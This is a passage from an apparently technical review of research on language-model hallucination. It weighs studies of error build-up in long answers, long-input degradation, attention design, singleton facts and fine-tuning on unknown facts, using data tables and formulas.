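The error rate per claim therefore rises, though slowly. Suppose a biography of 100 words contains 15 facts and one of 500 words contains 75. The expected number of false facts then rises from 0.8 to 7.1. At a constant rate it would have reached 4.1, so about half of the increase comes from making more claims. Most of the longer biographies would fail LeCun's test, which allows no errors, but nine in ten of their facts would be right, so a text can evidently return to the truth after an error.

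Zhao and colleagues then tested three explanations for the rise. The first was that early errors lead to later ones. They changed facts in the first sentence, for example moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The later sentences were 91.2% correct after the altered opening and 90.8% after the original. The second explanation was that the amount of preceding text causes the errors. A section on someone's career was 92.5% correct after a 100-word section on their early life and 92.3% correct after one of about 400 words.

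The remaining explanation is that the model runs out of facts it can reliably reproduce. A pair of 400-word texts, one on a person's early life and one on their career, was 86.0% correct. When each text covered both topics, with 200 words on each, the pair was 88.3% correct. Other pairs of topics gave similar differences. On this account, longer answers are less accurate mainly because they push the model towards obscure details, where Kalai and colleagues would expect errors anyway.

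The test with the false opening is less decisive than it looks, because few facts in a biography depend on the exact date of birth. An actor described as a surgeon might have fared worse. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that errors do breed further errors, and more so in larger models. He compared the rate of unsupported claims at the start and end of answers from 11 open models. These are his results for four sizes of the Qwen3 family on one benchmark, with the final column worked out from the other two:

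| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The largest model has by far the steepest relative rise, but it is also the most reliable at both ends. In percentage points, the rise is 9 for the smallest model, 23 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 17 for the largest. A model that starts at 63% has little room to get worse in relative terms. The paper's title therefore claims too much, although the rise within an answer is real and much larger than in GPT-4o.

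Chakrabarti also found that a claim was more likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim than if it followed a supported one, by a factor that rose from 1.08 in the 0.6-billion model to 1.71 in the 8-billion model. Zhao and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and called it weak. But if 9.5% of facts are false, a correlation of 0.1 means that about 19% of the facts that follow a false one are false, compared with about 9% of those that follow a true one, a factor of roughly two. The researchers disagree more about the importance of the effect than about its size. In GPT-4o, the correlation did not extend beyond the next fact.

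Neither figure proves that one error causes the next, since the model may have reached a part of the subject it learned badly. To test for causation, Chakrabarti intervened while the models were writing. A stronger model scored the candidates for each next token. Where the two models diverged strongly, he shifted probability away from the candidates on which their disagreement was unusually large or small, while keeping the average disagreement fixed. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. When he intervened only between one unsupported claim and the next claim, he prevented 21–60% of the repeats. This suggests that the choice of a few tokens matters a great deal. But the stronger model may also have supplied knowledge by steering the weaker one away from false candidates, and keeping the average fixed doesn't rule that out.

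In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise long documents, divided each summary into fifths and scored how well the document supported the claims in each fifth. With source texts of about 8,000 tokens, the score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of long summaries to 0.61 in the last. The decline was milder in short summaries and appeared across Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and government reports. Running out of facts is a poor explanation for this decline, because the facts were in the prompt.

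Mistral 7B was an exception. Its scores in the last fifth were often as good as in the other fifths, so a decline isn't inevitable in a transformer trained on likelihood. Human-written summaries didn't show the decline either. On news articles, their scores dipped in the middle and recovered, while Llama's fell below 0.6 at the end.

Yang and colleagues suspect that the model relies too much on text it has already written. Llama's attention to its own earlier text was nearly four times as high in the final sentence of a summary as in the first or middle sentence, whereas Mistral's was similar throughout. With only two models, this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Summarising a document in chunks and merging the results raised Llama's score in the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75.

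### Long reasoning

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that required no prior knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on single turns also fell, even though the scoring didn't penalise a model again for carrying forward an earlier wrong total.

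Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from that of earlier errors by rewriting the history of the model's answers. After 100 turns of correct answers, the largest models were nearly perfect. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. This is the clearest demonstration of exposure bias in these studies, because only the number of errors changed while the length stayed the same. Sinha and colleagues connect the effect to likelihood training, because a history full of mistakes makes another mistake the likely continuation.

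Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. That could be because the training rewards success instead of likely continuations. It could also be because these models drop their earlier reasoning from the history and work out each turn afresh. Deleting the old turns also helped ordinary models, which supports the second explanation. Telling those models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

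Reasoning models could also do far more within a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100. GPT-5, the best model in this 2025 comparison, managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent and permanent, as in LeCun's formula, it would make about one error in 10,000 steps. The length at which the formula predicts that answers will fail therefore depends heavily on $e$, and small improvements in accuracy per step allow much longer answers.

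Long reasoning helps most when the prompt contains everything the model needs. Arbuzov and colleagues make the same distinction for another method, which samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. It raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, because different attempts tend to go wrong in different places. The method doesn't help when the model never learned a necessary fact, because every attempt lacks it.

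## Experiments on the length of the input

A long prompt could cause errors even when the answer is a single word. If the missing-bound premise holds for inputs, a model should give more false answers as the prompt grows, even if the question and the relevant facts stay the same. A model can miss information in a long prompt or invent information that isn't there, but most experiments measure only missed information.

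### How length could cause errors

One possible mechanism is softmax crowding, also called attention dilution, in which irrelevant tokens draw attention away from a relevant one. Mohsin and colleagues work out how high the relevant token's score must be to keep a share $p$ of the attention among $N$ tokens:

$$s \approx \ln N + \ln M + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $M$ is the average of $e^{x}$ over the scores $x$ of the irrelevant tokens. If those scores follow a standard normal distribution, $M$ is about 1.65, which gives these numbers:

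| Tokens in the text | Share of attention if the score stays at 7.4 | Score needed for a share of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 9% | 9.7 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 12.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 14.3 |

A text a thousand times as long needs a score only about twice as high.

Dilution comes from the softmax function, and other functions avoid it. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses entmax, which can set low weights to exactly zero. In one version of entmax, a single relevant token gets all the attention once it scores one point higher than every other token, however long the text is.

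Models also get little training on pairs of distant tokens. Mohsin and colleagues report that in SlimPajama, a large collection of web text, fewer than 20% of the token pairs in a 2,048-token window are more than half a window apart. This is partly because only a quarter of the pairs are that far apart even in a text that fills the window. Mohsin and colleagues prove that the expected training signal for a pair of positions is at most proportional to how often the pair contributes to training. Attention between rarely paired positions therefore stays close to its untrained starting values.

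Position encodings can fail at long distances too. Attention alone would treat a text as an unordered collection of tokens, so the network needs a way to represent order. The original transformer added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector. As two positions move apart, their patterns become unrelated on average and provide little useful information for attention. Many current models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors used in attention by angles that grow with position. Beyond the training length, the slowest rotations reach angles that never occurred in training.

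### Padding the prompt

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant essays between the facts and the question in short problems. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat word for word 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 percentage points.

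They then masked the padding, so that the model's attention skipped it entirely. The model attended to exactly the same tokens as in the short problem, only further apart. Accuracy still fell:

| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no padding | Mistral 7B, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
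| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing code | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The masked tokens change only the distance between the facts and the question, which suggests that position causes these losses. Dilution can't explain them, because masked tokens receive no attention. In another version, Du and colleagues put blank spaces before the facts and left the question directly after them. This kept the distance the same, but accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Dilution could explain that loss, since the spaces do receive attention.

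Larger commercial models were less affected. With 30,000 blank spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. A Claude model fell from 82% to 15% on MMLU, but its published results are identical for two tasks, so they may contain a mistake.

Shortening the input recovered much of the lost accuracy. Mistral's score on school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of input rose from 35.5% to 66.7% when it first copied out the relevant facts and then solved the problem in a fresh prompt containing only those facts. This is good evidence that length itself was causing errors. But not all of the errors were inventions. In one example with 25,000 blank spaces, a model correctly wrote that $x_2$ equals 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value and gave no answer.

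### Changing the attention but not the objective

If these failures came from the likelihood objective, a different form of attention should make little difference. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, compared small transformers with 345 million parameters, all pretrained on texts of 8,000 tokens. They tested how often each model could find one fact hidden in a longer text:

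| Attention and position encoding | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, RoPE | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | not reported |
| The same model, adjusted after training | 100% | 99% | 92% | 44% | not reported |
| Ordinary attention, HoPE | 100% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| HiLS attention, HoPE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

HoPE keeps only the fast rotations of RoPE, whose angles all occur in training. HiLS selects a limited number of relevant text chunks for each token to attend to. The adjustment in the second row slows the rotations and sharpens the attention without retraining. The results range from total failure at twice the training length to near-perfect success at 64 times the training length. This is strong evidence that attention and position encoding, not the training objective, limit a model's ability to find facts.

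Dilution is only part of the explanation. A model using Native Sparse Attention, which also selects chunks, kept its attention almost as concentrated as HiLS did but found only 25% of the facts at 32,000 tokens. It ranked the right chunk first less often as the text grew.

A version of HiLS without any position encoding got worse at long inputs as training went on. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its average accuracy on three tasks rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128,000. Meanwhile, a token's position became easier to read from the network's internal vectors. Hu and colleagues think the network had learned position patterns that hold only within the first 8,000 tokens. If so, accuracy on long inputs fell because the training texts were bounded in length, which is the opposite of the cause literally stated in the combined claim.

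Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution inside a model. They trained a 600-million-parameter model to name the document that answers a query, with every document in its input. When the number of documents rose from 500 to 10,000, the part of one layer's attention output that came from the right document fell from 0.91 to 0.01 times the size of the whole. The model named the right document for 95.8% of queries with 500 documents and 0.2% with 10,000.

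Adding documents also makes the search harder, whatever method is used. A standard retriever compares each document with the query separately, so it never processes a long input. On the same queries, its score fell from 95.5% to 20.2% as documents were added, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. Gemini's decline is therefore weak evidence that the longer input harmed its performance.

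Another set of questions, HotpotQA, separates the two effects better. The standard retriever fell from 99.0% to 79.5%, while the small language model fell from 97.0% to 0.5%. When Gollapudi and colleagues passed only the 256 most promising documents to the later layers, the model recovered to 78.5%. Nearly all of the model's loss beyond the retriever's therefore came from how it used attention.

### Whether longer inputs lead to more invention

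In 2023, researchers found that models used facts at the beginning or end of a long prompt more reliably than facts in the middle, a pattern called "lost in the middle". Recent models no longer show much of this at moderate lengths. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) generated an encyclopedia of fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, and asked five models about facts placed 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through. In texts of up to about 64,000 tokens, the models recalled 98–100% of the facts, so recall in the middle can't have been much worse than at the ends. At about 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash recalled 93–100%, depending on the format of the text, but Claude Sonnet 5 recalled only 67–87%.

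Recall tests don't show how often a model invents things when the information is missing. For that, a test needs questions that the documents can't answer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, put such questions to 35 open-weight models, some about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents and others about details that a particular document leaves out. These are the shares of invented answers for six of the models, each at the sampling setting that gave the fewest:

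| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |

The fabrication rate rose between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens in 19 of the 26 models tested at both lengths and fell in the other seven. The median change was an increase of about four percentage points. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens had a higher rate at that length than at 32,000, though for one the increase was less than a point.

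The missing-bound premise predicts this increase with length, but the test doesn't isolate length. The longer inputs contained more documents, and so more material that a model could mistake for an answer. The pattern also didn't hold for every model in Roig's earlier, smaller study, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026). GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose similarly, from 10.2% to 78.6%, but Qwen3 Next's fell from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 15.2% at 200,000.

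Differences between models are much larger than the usual effect of length. At 32,000 tokens, the rates ranged from 1.2% to 78.3%. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts that were in the documents (91.5% and 90.2%), so poor attention to the documents can't explain why GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3.4% of the unanswerable questions and Llama to 49.5%. Roig suspects that some developers trained their models not to invent answers.

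Eliav asked five models, which also included Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, about details missing from the encyclopedia, and none of their 5,760 answers contained an invented detail. Three of the models received inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and the other two up to 512,000. Most of these models are newer than Roig's, but the questions also differ, so it isn't clear which difference accounts for the better result.

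The refusal rate rose with length. Some of Eliav's questions contained a false figure that the text could correct, such as a wrong width for a star. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer 15% of these at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000. Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from zero to 90% at 128,000. A model that refuses nearly everything will invent nothing, so the absence of invented answers is less impressive at the longest lengths. Gemini is a better test, because at 512,000 tokens it refused only 25% of these questions and still recalled nearly all the facts it was asked for.

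The zero also applies only to questions about missing details. In one format at 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 got about 20 of 60 recall questions wrong. Three quarters of those errors were refusals, so about five were presumably false answers.

Longer inputs therefore make models more likely to miss information, and the experiments that change attention or position encoding explain much of that effect. They don't explain why one model then invents an answer and another declines to give one. That difference seems to depend on how developers trained the models, and the training objective could matter there.

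### What a supplied document changes

These experiments mainly concern contextual hallucination and missed information. Chuang (2026), in *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models*, treats factual hallucination as a separate problem, which arises when a model's parameters lack a fact or store it weakly. A false birthday given in reply to a one-line question is a factual hallucination, since the prompt contains no document for the model to overlook.

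Even contextual hallucination doesn't require a long prompt. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026) ran a small Qwen model 10,000 times on each of three tasks that asked it to return a particular word from a short prompt, and it sometimes returned the wrong one. Besides long inputs, the proposed causes they list include conflict between the prompt and what the model learned in training. The trigram example also shows that too little context can cause errors.

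The masked MMLU problems may be an exception to this separation. They test general knowledge, and Llama's accuracy on them fell by 21 points when only the distance between parts of the prompt changed. Long input may therefore also make it harder for a model to use facts it has learned. But this is only weak evidence, because a model that misread the question would also lose points.

Supplying the right document usually reduces factual hallucination. The facts in Eliav's encyclopedia are fictional and, like the birthdays in the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, follow no pattern that would let a model work them out. A model would almost never guess them correctly without the text, but all five models answered nearly every question correctly when given it, at up to 64,000 tokens. The lower bound for unseen facts no longer applies because the model only has to find the fact in the document.

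In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program picks documents and adds them to the prompt. Du and colleagues note that performance often levels off or declines as the program adds more documents, and their padding experiments offer an explanation. One page with the right birthday can keep a model from guessing, but hundreds of other pages make the date harder to use.

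## Experiments that control the training data

If the singleton theorem describes real training, a model should hallucinate more when more of the facts in its training text appear only once. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by changing how often facts repeat while keeping the likelihood objective.

### Facts that repeat and facts that don't

The experiments began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The training data were lines from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Each model's training sample contained 10,000 lines, drawn with repeats. In some samples a few lines appeared many times, and in others almost every line appeared only once. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lines that were false rose roughly linearly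 from about 0% to about 50%.

The theorem's lower bound implies that a model trained only on singletons must be badly calibrated if it is wrong only half the time, and miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites the experiment in support of the theory and notes that simple counts in the training data can predict hallucination if the model is calibrated well enough. The counts alone would have predicted about twice the actual hallucination rate for the bigram models in this experiment.

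The design changes the number of distinct films as well as the singleton rate. Every sample had 10,000 lines, so samples with more repetition contained fewer distinct films. A bigram model that has just written "drama" picks a year that followed "drama" in any line, and with fewer films there are fewer wrong years to pick. Part of the effect may therefore come from the model's short context. Trigram models gave similar results.

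Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four transformers on invented biographies, and the models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was low. To test the effect of deliberate miscalibration, they trained T5-Small normally for two thirds of the run on data with a singleton rate of 28%. For the final third, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy in completing prompts about a particular person stayed near its level before the repetition. Without the repetition, accuracy kept rising slowly but hallucination remained high, so improving accuracy and reducing hallucination seem to conflict.

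The extra copies concentrate the model's probability on a small set of biographies, so it produces those more often when it writes freely. This is another example of the trade-off between breadth and validity, and Miao and Kearns warn that the model may favour the repeated facts. The method's effect also depends on the model and on when the repetition occurs. In two sizes of GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, repetition late in training increased hallucination. Repetition at the start lowered it by 8–10%, and repetition at both ends made little difference.

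Training with the repeated examples still maximised likelihood, but the text was different. A developer can therefore change the hallucination rate considerably without altering the objective.

### Confidence about strangers

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter transformer from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, drawn independently so the model could not infer one from another. The biographies varied in wording, and the tests used sentences the model had not seen about that person.

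In this set-up, researchers can calculate the exact loss of a model that knows nothing about individuals. Birthplaces came from a list of 800 cities, so a model that spreads its probability evenly over them has a loss of $\ln 800$, or 6.68. The transformer quickly reached the corresponding loss for all attributes and then stayed there for a long time. The length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. The model learned who was born where only after the plateau. A recurrent network went through the same phases.

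Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people who never appeared in training. Until the end of the plateau, the model predicted the general distribution of attributes for them, which is the best prediction available. Once it began to learn about individuals, it also began to predict specific, wrong attributes for unseen people. It was overconfident in these predictions, though less confident than in its predictions for people it had learned about.

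The singleton theorem doesn't predict this overconfidence, because a model would be wrong about nearly every stranger even if it spread its guesses evenly over the 800 cities. Overconfidence about strangers would also increase the likelihood loss if the training data included them. A model that put 90% of its probability on one randomly chosen city and spread the rest over the other 799 would have an average loss on strangers of about 9.0, compared with 6.68 for even guessing. But every biography in training described someone from the same fixed population, so training never penalised overconfidence about strangers. The model learned to answer confidently about people in that population, and did the same for names outside it.

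Learning also depended on how often each person appeared. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model then learned about the rarest people slowly. Training first on a subset of the people and then on everyone left the model with more knowledge at the end. The effect of a fact's rarity therefore depends on the rest of the training data and the order of training.

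### Teaching a trained model new facts

Fine-tuning examples may contain facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how such facts affect Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

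The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the harm appeared only as it learned them. A simple formula fitted the test accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned so far, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. Learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the set therefore lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Long training on only unknown facts cut accuracy on facts the model had previously always got right to 55.8%, compared with 98.4% after the same amount of training on well-known facts.

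Stopping early avoided most of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The last two columns here follow from their published accuracy and answer rates:

| Training answer for unknown facts | Length of training | Questions answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Stopped early | 100% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
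| The correct answer | Full | 100% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 58.7% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" | Full | 55.6% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

The new labels removed more than half of the wrong answers and some of the right ones. All four models were trained to maximise likelihood, but their training text differed in whether it gave an answer or an abstention for facts the model lacked.

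One explanation for the harm is that a model trained to answer questions beyond its knowledge learns to guess. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier evidence for this from fine-tuned models, which answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers given to unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data. It also describes a different effect, in which the words of newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

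Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the guessing explanation against two others, that the model might run out of capacity or that new facts might damage similar old ones. They taught a small Qwen model up to a million invented places and their countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Its accuracy on facts it had known fell by 39 percentage points after it learned a million places with city-like names, but by at most 4 points after it learned a million with codes.

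If capacity were the problem, the codes should have done similar damage. The damage also grew with resemblance. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two kinds of mixture, and 10.3 for the city-like names. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each place and each country has a vector. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of country $y$ for Milan by

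$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\ k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $u$ stands for the countries' vectors, $\bar u$ for their average under the model's current prediction, and $k$ for the places' vectors. The last factor measures how similar the two places are inside the network. If it is large, Greece gains on Italy as the answer for Milan. For a random code it is small, and Milan stays in Italy.

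The guessing explanation could still be partly right, because a model could learn to guess about names that look like cities without learning to guess about codes. Gekhman and colleagues also found that learning unknown facts lowered accuracy on kinds of questions that were absent from the fine-tuning set. For example, training on where one thing is located can encourage errors about who founded something else. Such errors are harder to attribute to similar places overwriting one another.

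To prevent the damage, Kaplan and colleagues added a second term to the loss that penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones.

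### One process for true and false conclusions

New facts can also lead a model to conclusions that the training text doesn't contain. If a model learns that some people live in Paris and speak French, and then that Raul lives in Paris, it may conclude that Raul speaks French. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same process makes a model conclude that Raul codes in Java if the other people it learned about in Paris happen to code in Java. They call this process out-of-context reasoning because the model combines facts from training rather than from the prompt.

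They fine-tuned five models on invented people. For a fifth of the people, the text gave both a fact and a second fact that always went with it. For the others it gave only the first, and the test was to predict the second. The table shows the average rank of the answer that fits the pattern, with 0 as the best possible:

| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
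|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

There were ten candidate answers, five of them of the right kind (colours, for example). A model that ranked those five first, but in random order, would give the correct answer an average rank of 2. The results for several of the arbitrary pairings are not much better than that, and Qwen2's 4.55 is no better than choosing at random among all ten. But Gemma and OLMo clearly learned the link between countries and programming languages, from only a handful of people per country.

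Recognising such a conclusion as a mistake requires knowledge from outside the fine-tuning data. In those data, people from the same country always use the same programming language, where one is mentioned, so the prediction is reasonable from the data alone. People reject it because they know that a person's country doesn't determine which programming language they use.

Huang and colleagues then reduced the problem to a one-layer transformer in which a matrix of weights links people to answers. They trained one version with this matrix as the product of two matrices, as in ordinary transformers, and another with a single matrix. Both versions can represent the same functions, and both reached zero training loss. Only the first predicted the second fact for people who had appeared in training without it.

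A small table of numbers shows why. Let the columns be two people and the rows a fact and its companion. The training text covers three of the four entries, and training has to settle on a value $x$ for the last:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

Gradient descent on the combined matrix favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. That sum is $3 + x^2$, so $x$ becomes 0 and the model makes no inference. When the matrix is instead trained as a product of two factors, gradient descent favours the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. This norm is 2.24 at $x = 0$ and falls to its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$, where the second column equals the first, so the model treats the second person like the first.

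A model with the combined matrix can still hallucinate. In the experiment it gave equal probability to all 20 possible companions, so a randomly drawn answer would be wrong 95% of the time, even where the pattern was real. But the comparison shows that the likelihood objective doesn't determine which falsehoods a model will produce. Two networks with the same data, the same loss and the same range of possible functions treated an unseen case differently because their weights were arranged differently.

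### When a frequent association beats a true one

Associations can also mislead a model even when the prompt contains the information that should rule them out. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* gives the example of a prompt describing a successful singer, born in New York, whose name starts with "El". The model names Elton John, who was born in England, instead of Elvis Crespo, who fits the description. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes this error more likely, because Elton John wrote songs for the film.

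The paper measures how strongly a part of the input, $\tilde s$, is associated with a piece of output, $\tilde o$, by

$$\Psi(\tilde o, \tilde s) = \log\frac{P(\tilde o \mid \tilde s)}{P(\tilde o)}$$

If the parts of a prompt act independently, their associations add up. Suppose both singers are equally common overall and the associations have these invented values:

| Part of the prompt | Elton John | Elvis Crespo |
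|---|---|---|
| "successful singer" and "El" | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| "born in New York" | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Sentence about *The Lion King* | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Total with that sentence | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The birthplace favours Elvis Crespo, but Elton John's stronger link to singing outweighs it, making John $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, times as likely as Crespo. The extra sentence raises this ratio to about 12, although not having seen a film isn't evidence of having written its music.

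The paper also describes a way to find the words responsible for an error. A program starts with single tokens from the prompt, replaces the others at random and counts how often the same false answer comes back. It keeps the 20 most effective candidates, adds another token to each and repeats. When the chosen words made up half of each prompt, they reproduced the original error 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, against 19.8% for the best standard method that finished. In one case, GPT-4o was given a link to a preprint and asked for a summary, but it described a different, more famous paper on the Adam optimiser. It did so again when the rest of the prompt was gibberish or a sentence about a cat.

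OLMo's training text is public, so the researchers could search it for the source of these associations. They measured the share of documents with the triggering words that also contained the false answer. This share correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the words reproduced the error. The correlation supports the theory, but words that occur together in documents may share a subject, which could produce the error in some other way.

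*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) includes more controlled experiments, with models trained from scratch on synthetic text. The hallucination rate rose with the logarithm of how many times more common the dominant knowledge was than the knowledge it displaced, so each doubling of that ratio added about the same number of percentage points. The rate also rose with model size, whereas one would expect it to fall if these errors came from too little capacity.

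At first sight this contradicts the singleton account, which blames rare facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found both patterns in Llama 3 8B by sorting its answers according to how popular their subjects were on Wikipedia:

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Wrong through an association with the subject | Wrong without such an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
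| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The model makes errors on obscure subjects because it has learned too little about them. It has learned a great deal about popular subjects, but some of this leads it to the wrong answer. Such associations account for about 1% of the errors on obscure subjects and 29% on popular ones.

### Errors about facts the model knows

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether larger commercial models make such errors about facts they know. In one example, many models asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The researchers suspect that the models give this answer, despite the purpose of the trip, because training text so often links short distances with walking.

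The main test used 2,925 descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. The models also answered separate questions about the decisive facts. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both separate questions correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. More reasoning cut this error rate to under 3%. For GPT-5.2, the rate fell only from 7.9% to 6.3%. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight model settings made no errors. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain many of the original mistakes.

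The evidence for a link to training frequency is much weaker. Hu and colleagues prove that a sufficiently common association will override the right answer, but they assume that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the model towards either one, which is close to assuming the result. They had no access to the training data, so they used fame as a rough substitute for frequency. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The researchers conclude that specific links, such as that between a scientist and a prize, matter more than fame, but they did not count those links either.

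### What the objective contributes

Every run in these experiments uses a likelihood objective, so the objective can't explain why one run produces more falsehoods than another, although it may still be necessary for all of them. The experiments show that the frequency of facts in the training data changes the hallucination rate under this objective, but they can't show how much of that rate would remain under a different one. The best-controlled experiments also use small models and unrelated, artificial facts. In real text, frequent facts tend to appear in more varied wording and alongside more related facts, so the effect of frequency alone may be different.

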